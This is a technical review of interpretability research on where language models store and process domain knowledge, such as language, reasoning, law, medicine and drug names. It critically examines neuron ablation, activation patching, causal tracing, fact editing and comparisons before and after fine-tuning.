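The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, which is often wrong. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(z − 2), and z is 3 in the original and 0 in the alternative. The gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is 3, but the true effect is 1 because the output stops falling once z is below 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a weak relationship, with an R²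 of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to non-linear steps in the rest of the network. These errors may not cancel out over many examples. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the same components tend to have errors in the same direction on every prompt of a task.

These errors could affect which neurons Han and colleagues chose, but not their measurements of damage, because they measured damage by replacing the activations and running the model again.

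### Separate neurons for four kinds of task

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest attribution, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons in models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

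An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two sets of equal size share about 23 per cent of their neurons, so even tasks in the same domain depend mostly on different neurons. Two random sets would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than chance would produce, and the domains are only partly separate.

The damage was more selective. The researchers set the neurons tied to one task to the values they had on the alternative version of another task's questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains. The table shows the results by the domain the neurons came from.

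| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would reduce it to 19.1. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The study does not report the effect of switching off randomly chosen neurons, but the losses in other domains provide much the same comparison because they come from removing the same number of important neurons.

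The size of the loss also depends on how the activations are replaced. Swapping in an activation from the alternative version pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas setting a neuron to zero or to its average only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with swapped activations, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Within physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points respectively. The losses in other domains remained smaller with every method, so the selectivity doesn't depend on swapping. But most of the loss from swapping shows only that these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, not that the model needs them to answer correctly.

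Selectivity also weakened as the researchers replaced more neurons. In the same model, the loss within a domain was 12.9 times the loss elsewhere when they replaced 0.05 per cent of neurons, 4.7 times at 1 per cent and 2.6 times at 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2 per cent and reported a ratio of up to 2.4 for subjects. The measures differ, but part of the gap between the two studies' results may come from the number of neurons they removed.

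### Wording and answer format as alternative explanations

Physical questions mention objects and social questions mention feelings, so shared vocabulary could produce the grouping. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. Grouping by neuron overlap had reached an index of 0.78. The best of four prompt-similarity measures, a model that compares the meaning of sentences, reached 0.39, and word counts reached 0.12. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning, although this control weakened the effect more than controlling for the other measures did.

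They also repeated the analysis with GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. Its overlaps were only weakly grouped by domain, and most of the grouping disappeared when they left out the language tasks. The questions alone therefore don't produce the pattern. However, GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning question, so a method that looks for neurons distinguishing the two versions would find little, even if the model represents the topics separately.

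These controls address only the prompts, but the answers could also produce overlap. Many of the arithmetic, sequence and code tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that distinguish 3 from 1 would appear in all of them even if the model computed the answers in unrelated ways. The format could also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use one template with two worked examples. In mixture-of-experts models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that neurons for multiple-choice and free-form tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 35 per cent, compared with more than 60 per cent between samples in the same format.

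The four domains are also much broader than academic fields. A question about a drug and one about a contract may both require recall and some logic, and this study doesn't test whether they depend on different neurons.

### Law, medicine and mathematics

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared professional fields in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They ran seven tests on seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Three of the tests covered law: LexEval (Chinese law), a LexGLUE task on US court decisions, and LEXam (Swiss law exams). The other four were MedQA (medical exams), GSM8K (maths word problems), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) and WMT19 (translation).

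Their attribution score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. This estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, but doesn't use a second version of the question for comparison, so a neuron that helps the model produce any valid answer can score highly on every test. They also counted coordinates inside attention blocks as neurons. According to *AtP* (2024), gradient estimates are especially likely to miss important components there, because an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes even when a large change would matter.

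Switching off the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each test mainly reduced the score on that test in Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, nearly every score fell close to zero, whichever test's neurons were switched off. Results were similar for most tests in Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although switching off the GSM8K neurons reduced only the GSM8K score.

Neurons that appeared in the top 0.5 per cent for all seven tests partly explain this. Llama had 2,055 of them, or 37 per cent of each set, while Qwen3-8B had only 316, or 6 per cent, and GPT-OSS-20B had none. When Onami and colleagues left these shared neurons on and switched off the rest of a set, the harm fell mostly on the matching test in all the models. The general collapse in Qwen3-8B therefore depended on switching off these 316 neurons too.

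The three legal tests had relatively similar sets of neurons, and in three models switching off the neurons for one test also tended to reduce scores on the other two. The tests cover different legal systems and languages, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. But all three are multiple-choice, as are MedQA and PIQA, and in four models the legal sets also overlapped substantially with the sets for those two tests. The similarity among the legal sets could therefore come from legal knowledge or from reading a long question and choosing an option.

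### Lost knowledge or broken output

Onami and colleagues interpret the collapse as evidence that the neurons are essential for each task. The scores are too low to show a loss of knowledge. PIQA has two options, so a model that knew nothing about the physical world would still get about half the questions right by choosing at random. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model and test | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Chosen neurons off |
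|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, PIQA | 87.5 | 84.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, PIQA | 82.4 | 82.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIQA | 11.2 | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, PIQA | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2 | 43.6 | 1.4 |

The model that scored 1.4 per cent on PIQA very likely stopped producing answers that the scoring method could recognise. To score that low by choosing options, it would have had to identify the right answers and avoid them. The translations were also almost entirely unusable in six of the seven models, where the score for word overlap with the correct translation fell below 0.4 out of 100.

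Some scores were below chance before any neurons were switched off, including 0.8 per cent for Gemma-4-E4B on PIQA. Switching off random neurons more than tripled the scores of GPT-OSS-20B on PIQA and Qwen3-8B on LEXam. This is unlikely to have added knowledge of physics or Swiss law, but it can change how a model formats its answers. These models' scores seem to depend heavily on whether the answer is in the expected form.

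A model with broken output may also have lost knowledge, and these scores can't separate the two. Counting invalid answers would show how much of the collapse comes from format. Researchers can also compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, as Armstrong and colleagues did for subjects and Han and colleagues did for all their tasks. The model then always gives a valid answer, and a model that has lost its knowledge should score near chance. It could still know an answer but fail to match it to its letter, so researchers should also test the same facts with questions that don't use letters.

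### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in nearly every part of the design.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Onami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Four groups of academic subjects | Language and three kinds of reasoning | Seven tests, three of them legal |
| Parameters | 1.5 to 7 billion | 24 to 123 billion | 4 to 20 billion |
| Basis for choosing neurons | Average activation over the question | Estimated effect on the choice between two answers | Estimated effect on the correct answer |
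| Neurons switched off | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Replacement | Zero | Activation from the alternative question | Zero |
| Scoring | Probability of answer letters | Probability of two answers | Match with the correct answer |

How neurons are chosen is probably one of the most important differences between the studies. Average activation identifies neurons that respond to much of a text, which suits languages. Attribution at the final token identifies neurons that affect the answer, including ones that respond briefly or are involved in many subjects. Le and Li show that switching off the neurons chosen by each method can cause very different damage, even in the same model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find other relevant neurons.

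The choice of domains may matter as much. Subtracting two numbers and judging someone's feelings require different operations, while biology and history questions may require much the same operation on different facts. A model could use separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning but overlapping neurons to store facts from all academic fields. The findings on subjects and on reasoning would then both be correct.

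The effect of model size is harder to assess. Switching off language and code neurons did more damage in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the three models come from different families. The six large models show no clear trend with size. The overlap within domains was 3.5 times the overlap between domains at both 24 and 70 billion parameters, and the highest ratio, 5.9, came from a model with 32 billion.

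To settle the question for academic fields, researchers could write minimal pairs about medicine, law, chemistry and history, all with the same answer format and similar difficulty. They would use half of the questions to choose neurons in one large model, both by activation and by attribution, then switch those neurons off and measure the damage on the other half. They would reduce errors in the attribution scores by patching the leading candidates exactly. Zhang and colleagues have shown that, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, a few hundred exact measurements per layer can also improve the estimates for the remaining neurons.

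The experiment would need a range of set sizes and several random sets of neurons, matched to the chosen neurons by layer and average activation. It would also use Spanish and Chinese questions in the same format to measure the damage when domains are known to have separate neurons. Finally, it would test the same facts in a second format, such as sentence completion. If switching off neurons chosen from multiple-choice questions about medicine also harmed medical sentence completion, but did little harm to law in either format, those neurons would be causally selective for medicine. If it harmed multiple-choice answers in every field but left sentence completion intact, the neurons would be tied to the multiple-choice format rather than to medicine.

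## Tracing medical and drug knowledge through the layers

Switching off neurons shows what an answer depends on, but not how the model builds it from layer to layer. To study this, researchers copy hidden states from one run of a model into another and see how the answer changes. They have done this for drug classes, diseases and general facts such as the location of a building. In most of these studies, information about a drug or person affects the answer in earlier layers at the tokens that name it, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. The findings on how information moves are therefore fairly consistent, but they are much weaker evidence about which parameters store a fact.

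### Copying a hidden state between two runs

This method, activation patching, takes three runs. Khwaja and colleagues apply it to the question about ergotamine and araldite:

1. In the clean run, the question asks for a vasoconstrictor, so the answer is A. The researchers save the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the question asks for a bronchoconstrictor, so the answer is B.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the bronchoconstrictor question again, but the researchers replace one activation, such as the hidden state of a single token after layer 5, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

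The measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for A minus its raw score for B:

effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.8 in the patched run. The effect is 3.8/5 = 0.76, so the copied activation restores about three-quarters of the preference for A. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where copying restores the answer.

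Some high values on such a map are inevitable. Copying the embeddings of all the changed tokens gives exactly 1, because it restores the clean question. Copying the last token's hidden state after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. The informative results come from the layers in between.

Researchers can also remove a layer by passing the previous layer's hidden state on unchanged. If the answer gets worse, the model needed something from the removed layer, but this could be grammar or the ability to follow instructions rather than knowledge of drugs. Gradient saliency leaves the model intact and calculates how much a tiny change in a layer's weights would alter the loss on the correct answer. The loss can be sensitive to a layer's weights even if that layer doesn't store the fact.

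### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

Early attempts to locate facts used general knowledge. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 12-layer encoder, using sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and summed the gradients. For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored highly across most of its paraphrases.

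About four "knowledge neurons" remained per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons may represent the relation rather than the individual fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) later challenged the idea that these neurons store facts.

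*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then restores one saved activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

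Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when they process its last token. To test this, they changed the weights of one such block so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, ROME, treats the block's second matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model recalls about it. It looks for a small change to W that satisfies

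new W × k = new v

while disturbing other keys as little as possible. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were.

### Drug classes and drug names

Khwaja and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical version of Llama. Both models have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Llama answered 90 per cent of the two-option questions correctly, and OpenBioLLM answered 92 per cent. Copying the hidden states of the tokens that name the drug class restored the clean answer when it was done in roughly the first ten layers. Copying them in later layers had much less effect, presumably because the hidden states of other tokens already contained the class by then.

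Copying the output of a single feed-forward block had little effect, so the researchers copied a window of about ten neighbouring blocks at a time. With windows in the early layers, the largest effect at the class tokens averaged 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. Early feed-forward blocks therefore contribute to the representation of the class, but each window covers almost a third of the model, so the experiment cannot isolate a specific layer.

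The strongest early effects came from tokens in the middle of the class name, whereas Meng and colleagues had found them at the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that drug classes may use a different mechanism from facts. The choice of questions could also explain the difference. "Vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" both end in "agents", so the hidden state of that token starts out identical in both runs, and copying it in the earliest layers restores almost nothing. Causal tracing avoids this problem because it corrupts every token of the subject with random noise.

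The experiment also traces the class named in the question more than the model's knowledge of ergotamine. The words "ergotamine" and "araldite" appear in both runs, so copying their early hidden states from one run to the other would have little effect even if those states contained everything the model knows about the two compounds.

Khwaja and colleagues tested whether single tokens encode a drug class by training probes to tell adrenergic alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists, and central nervous system stimulants from depressants. Probes on individual tokens scored between 0.52 and 0.64 before the first layer. Probes on the sum of all tokens in the class name scored 1.00 at the same point and, with at most small exceptions, in later layers. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug class is spread over its tokens and already present in the embeddings.

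Spelling alone could produce these scores. Each probe distinguished only two class names, and the same names appeared in training and testing. The sum of the embeddings for "central nervous system stimulants" is the same vector in every prompt, so the probe only had to separate two fixed vectors. A probe on single tokens can't classify "central", "nervous" or "system", because they occur in both names. If a name had five tokens and four were common to both classes, even the best probe would score 0.6. Testing the probes on class names absent from training would show whether they detect any pharmacological information.

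Mo and colleagues changed the drug's name instead of the class. Their clean prompts contained invented drugs with real endings, such as "dimicillin". In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the ending with nonsense, as in "dimiglimto". In OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, copying a hidden state restored the response to the ending when the state came from the last token of the drug's name in layers 2 to 10, or from the last token of the prompt in later layers. In both drug studies, the early effect appears at tokens that differ between the two prompts, and the information later reaches the end of the prompt.

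Mo and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's response to a real drug comes from the ending:

ending's share = (p with only the real ending − p with neither part real) / (p for the real name − p with neither part real)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct definition. If p is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto, the ending accounts for (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75 per cent. The researchers sorted 653 drugs by whether the ending, the stem or the combination of both contributed most. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions.

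| Main source of the response | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 120 | 206 |
| Whole name | 115 | 157 |
| Stem, or no clear source | 34 | 40 |
| No reliable difference from a nonsense name | 384 | 250 |

For drugs in the first row, copying the hidden state of an invented name with the same ending worked almost as well as copying that of the real name. For drugs in the second row, copying the real name's hidden state had a larger effect. Much of what looks like knowledge of drug classes in the early layers may therefore be a rule about word endings.

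Such a rule is useful but can mislead. OLMo relied heavily on the ending for antazoline and, in an open-ended answer, attributed the mechanisms of another drug, naphazoline, to it. OLMo relied slightly more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training data (correlation of −0.21). Studies of common drugs may therefore find a different mechanism in the model from studies of rare ones.

### Medical maps of five models

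In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) tried to map where models process patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They studied Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B (a medical version of Gemma), Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. They combined four techniques, each with its own prompts.

| Technique | Meaning of a high value for a layer | Prompt about drugs |
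|---|---|---|
| UMAP and silhouette score | Related items form groups | A patient takes atorvastatin |
| Gradient saliency | The loss on the answer is sensitive to the layer's weights | Which drug to take for high cholesterol |
| Layer removal | The answer is worse without the layer | Side effects of metformin |
| Activation patching | Copying the layer's output restores the answer | Whether a common medication is Adderall or sertraline |

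UMAP, like t-SNE, arranges points in fewer dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. The silhouette score then compares an item's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Distances of 4 and 5 give a score of 0.2. A score near 1 means clear groups, and a negative score means that items tend to lie closer to another group than to their own.

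For the UMAP part of the map, Marinescu and colleagues marked the layers where the silhouette score rose fastest, except for ages, where they used a measure of how closely the points followed a line. For the other techniques, they marked layers with values in the top quarter. In the 80-layer Llama model, the marked layers were 0–5 for ages, 0–9 and 15–40 for symptoms, 0–5 or 27–37 for diseases, 15–45 for drugs and 0–40 for doses. They conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. But most analyses of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B placed it in the second half, so Llama's pattern is not general.

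The techniques' results agree only roughly, even within Llama. For doses, saliency and patching both pointed to the first half but to different layers, and UMAP provided no usable measure. The ranges for symptoms cover 36 of the 80 layers. Some layers would be in the top quarter even if the values were pure noise, so a marked layer is weak evidence by itself. Where two techniques' results differ, the cause could be the technique or the question. The prompts about age, for example, range from when a person legally becomes an adult to how long people live around the world.

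A bigger problem is that the study does not compare medicine with other fields. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that Llama's later layers probably store other kinds of knowledge, but they asked no questions about law or history. The removal test used one question per topic, and GPT-4o rated the damage to the answer from 1 to 10. If removing an early layer also ruined answers about contracts, that layer would not be specifically medical.

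The patching results for doses are especially unreliable. Effects should mostly lie between 0 and 1, but the averages at the best layers were 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen. Effects can be this large when the denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted differences, is small. For example, if the clean, corrupted and patched differences are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.5, the effect is 5, even though the model's outputs for the two original prompts barely differ. This may have happened with the dose prompts, which were about whether a patient would be stable or dead after 5 or 100 milligrams of amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure.

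In the study, Llama grouped drugs by medical specialty, such as cardiology, better than by mechanism of action. The best silhouette scores were 0.19 for specialty and 0.07 for mechanism, with uncertainties of 0.13 and 0.08, so both groupings are weak. The direction of the difference is more convincing, because specialty also scored higher in three of the other four models, with a tie in GPT-OSS, and in all six additional medical models, though several of those derive from Llama and so are not independent. Llama's grouping was clearest at layer 78, well outside the range of layers 15–45 on the study's map, because the map shows where groups form fastest.

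The age prompts covered ages 1 to 100. In the UMAP plots, Llama's hidden states followed a bent curve in many layers, and at layer 37 the curve broke between 17 and 18. The break could reflect the legal importance of turning 18, but UMAP can also split a continuous curve. A straight-line fit to the same projections predicted age almost perfectly at the best layer, and its R² averaged 0.98 across all layers. Age is therefore close to linear in most of the model, even if the curve bends or breaks in some layers.

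To study disease progression, the researchers wrote nine sentences for each of four diseases, from perfect health to death. Some late stages lay closer to health than earlier ones did. The researchers describe this as a circular pattern, but with only one sentence per stage, wording could easily produce it. In Parkinson's disease, the stage that most often lay closest to "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" was "Someone is unable to walk without assistance". Both begin "Someone is", while several of the stages between them begin "Someone has". Paraphrasing each stage would be a simple way to check whether wording matters. Lei and Cooper tested their spiral of chemical elements by using it to produce answers, but the researchers here did not test their curves this way.

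In the UMAP projections of both Gemma models' hidden states, the points collapsed into a few tight clumps in the middle layers and spread out again later. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that this wastes some of the model's capacity. But the information can't have disappeared, because later layers could not separate the prompts again if their hidden states had become identical. The projection used cosine distance, so a few oversized coordinates could have caused the collapse. Subtracting the average hidden state before projecting would test this.

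### Why tracing does not show where to edit

Marinescu and colleagues recommend that developers who want to remove medical biases fine-tune the layers on their maps. This assumes that the layer where a technique finds knowledge is also the best one to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on 652 general facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, had learned. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well a ROME edit worked at that layer.

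Tracing did not predict whether edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, layer choice explained less of the variation and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

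They explain, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because the hidden state is a sum. Suppose three layers each add 1 in favour of Seattle. An edit that adds 5 in favour of Paris will outweigh them whether or not it is made in one of those three layers, provided later layers use the result. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer originally supplied the fact.

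Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first copied the name's hidden state after a given layer into all later layers, to find the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. They then gave candidate layers the clean information and filled the layers in between with states from a prompt about Bill Gates.

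Facts needed a set of about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. The set skipped at least one intermediate layer in 79 per cent of cases in Qwen but only 33 per cent in Llama, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. For more than 80 per cent of facts in each model, a different set of layers also worked, usually a deeper and longer one. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in recalling the fact, even if the fact isn't stored at that step. They caution that models may not use the alternative sets in ordinary runs.

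Activation patching can't show where a fact is stored, because it copies the results of a computation and not the weights that produced them. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats components with large patching effects as ones that may collect and pass on information, and looks for the source by comparing a specialised model's weights with those of its base version.

### From stored fact to answer

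Other patching studies also suggest that information moves from the tokens that name something to the end of the prompt. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) traced 26 types of fact in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The subject mattered at its own tokens in layers 0 to 14, the relation at its own tokens in layers 0 to 10, and the answer at the last token from layer 15 onwards. Swapping the order of the subject and relation made little difference.

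The depth at which copying works best varies between fields. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) copied the last token's hidden state from a prompt that names a protein in words to one that identifies the same protein by a database code. Five models ranked the protein's correct location first about 12 per cent of the time with the code alone, and 38 to 63 per cent of the time with the copied state. The models could therefore use the name to retrieve knowledge that they mostly failed to retrieve from the code. Copying worked best 78 to 98 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 50 to 75 per cent in a chemistry test. The last token's state may already contain the answer this close to the output, so these depths don't necessarily show where the models store facts about proteins.

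Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, try to separate two kinds of information in that last token. Content is the fact that supports the answer, such as Africa. Routing information, such as the question being about Kenya, guides later layers to the right fact. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, two questions that each asked which continent a country is in, and took the difference between the two hidden states. They then removed the directions that distinguish continents and a direction for choosing between two items listed in a prompt, and treated what remained as a candidate for routing.

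This direction identified the country in question at every layer, even when the wording changed, which is unsurprising because the two questions contain different country names. In layers 28 to 36, but no others, changing the direction affected the answer more than random changes of the same size did. A measure of content was still rising through the later layers. The hidden state was closer to the correct continent than to the other country's continent for 70 per cent of questions at layer 21, 97 per cent at layer 28 and 100 per cent at layer 33.

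Deleting the direction at layer 32 weakened the model's preference for the correct continent, but the model still preferred that continent on all 96 questions. Reversing the direction, so that it pointed to the other country, changed the preferred answer on 15 questions, and replacing the whole hidden state changed the answer on all 96. Reversal also moved the content at layer 36 towards the wrong continent, while deletion had no reliable effect on that content. Later layers can therefore respond to this direction, but the experiment does not show that they need it to form the fact.

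In separate tests with questions that named two countries, Wei and colleagues found that later layers depended less on a general direction for which country the question asked about, but still depended on content. They describe this as a handoff from routing to content. The timing differed between models. In Gemma-3-4B, the effects of routing and content overlapped in the middle layers, while the researchers found no sustained range of layers in Llama-3.2-3B where routing affected the answer.

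## What specialist fine-tuning changes inside a model

Developers often make a medical or legal model by training a general one further on text from the field. The specialised model starts as a copy of the general one and keeps its architecture, so any difference between them should come from the extra training. If medical knowledge were stored in a separate part of the network, medical training might enlarge or move that part. Studies comparing such pairs have mostly found small changes to components that the general model already had. But most of the specialised models had little extra training, and some of the methods can't detect a reorganisation.

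### Two tests of medical terms

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a related medical model, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. The medical model's training data come from *UltraMedical*, in which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected about 410,000 medical instructions, just over half of them exam questions.

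Differences between the two models may reflect more than medical fine-tuning. Keng and Sun describe UltraMedical as a fine-tuned version of the Instruct model. But Zhang and colleagues built their earlier Llama 3 versions from the base model, which had no instruction training, and mixed in about 190,000 general examples. If they built the newer version the same way, it and Instruct were trained separately from the same base model, and some of their differences come from that separate general training.

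The first task is to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options, given an extract from a patient's record. The four wrong definitions closely resemble the right one. The second task is to judge whether a term in a record is jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Choosing the definition | Identifying jargon |
|---|---|---|
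| General model | 76.1 | 58.8 |
| Medical model | 74.1 | 53.1 |
| Guessing | 20 | 50 |

The general model did better on both, but the difference on definitions is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlap and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when the prompt no longer told the model that it was a clinical assistant. The medical model did better on medical exams, averaging 76.8 against the general model's 71.4, according to the medical model's own page, TsinghuaC3I's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped with the kind of question that dominated the training data.

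The gap between the two models on identifying jargon is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of a difference in medical knowledge. The models disagreed on 565 of the 2,990 items, and in 563 of these the medical model answered "jargon" and the general one "not jargon", so they differ almost entirely in how readily they call a term jargon.

The labels are also doubtful. Experts had marked every term as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as non-jargon if its medical definition resembled an everyday dictionary definition. Some of the medical model's "errors" may therefore match the original experts' judgments.

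### Splitting the output into contributions

Because the final hidden state is a sum, the scores for the answer letters are sums too:

score of an answer = sum of (weight × contribution to that answer) over all components

These models have 1,056 components, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks, and each normally has a weight of 1. Suppose three components change the score of A relative to B by 2, −0.5 and −1. The total is 0.5, so the model answers A. Setting the third component's weight to zero would raise the total to 1.5.

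Keng and Sun calculated how often each component's contribution, taken alone, favoured the right answer. On the definition task, the best components were in layers 17 to 31, and the same four ranked highest in both models. To compare the full rankings, they used a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to pairs near the top. It is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. The result was 0.72 for choosing definitions and 0.59 for identifying jargon. Keng and Sun conclude that fine-tuning adjusts the contributions of existing components and does not relocate knowledge of jargon.

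The agreement is substantial, but it is hard to say how much to expect without a baseline, such as a version of Llama fine-tuned on something other than medicine. Some of the disagreement on the second task may be noise, because many components score close to 50 per cent and small errors can reorder them. The ranking also counts a contribution of 0.01 towards the right answer as much as one of 2, so two models can have identical rankings even if one relies far more heavily on certain components.

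On the definitions task, ablating the 20 highest-ranked components reduced both models' accuracy to chance, while ablating random ones lowered it much more slowly. Removing the components that ranked highest in the other model had nearly the same effect. The ablation test included no multiple-choice questions from another field, so these components may handle answer letters rather than medicine. On the jargon task, removing the highest-ranked components did little more harm than removing random ones.

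They then froze both models and learned new weights for the 1,056 components from training examples. On the jargon task, this raised the medical model's accuracy from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent, closing about half of its original gap with the general model. The general model's accuracy fell from 58.8 to 57.8 per cent. The new weights almost eliminated a head in layer 30 and the feed-forward block in layer 29, both of which had pushed the medical model towards "jargon". Both were also among the best components for choosing definitions.

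Keng and Sun infer that fine-tuning had amplified these components too much. But "yes" was always option A in the standard prompt, so the components might promote the letter A rather than the idea of jargon. The general model was still more accurate when they swapped the letters, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the wrong answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

To find components that recognise jargon in more than one field, they also built a similar test from materials science abstracts and ran it on the general model. Nine components ranked in the top 50 on both jargon tests but not on a reading test with the same A/B format. If the two jargon rankings were unrelated, only two or three components would be expected in both lists. The most accurate of the nine, a head in layer 20, was right 76.9 per cent of the time in materials science but only 56.2 per cent in medicine.

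This is some evidence that the general model already recognises technical language across fields. But the materials terms were names of substances, properties and methods, sometimes several words long, while the other items were single words such as "couples", so a head could do well by recognising technical names or noun phrases without representing how specialised a term is.

### Changes that direct contributions miss

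A component can affect the answer directly or by changing what later components read. Suppose a block in layer 5 retrieves the meaning of "hydromyelia" and stores it in a form that only a head in layer 26 can use. The head turns it into evidence for answer B, so the decomposition attributes the whole effect to the head. If fine-tuning moved this retrieval from layer 5 to layer 12, every direct contribution could stay the same.

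Keng and Sun acknowledge that their conclusion doesn't rule out reorganisation through such indirect routes. This limitation matters because direct contributions mainly show the last step in Geva and colleagues' account, where later heads extract the answer.

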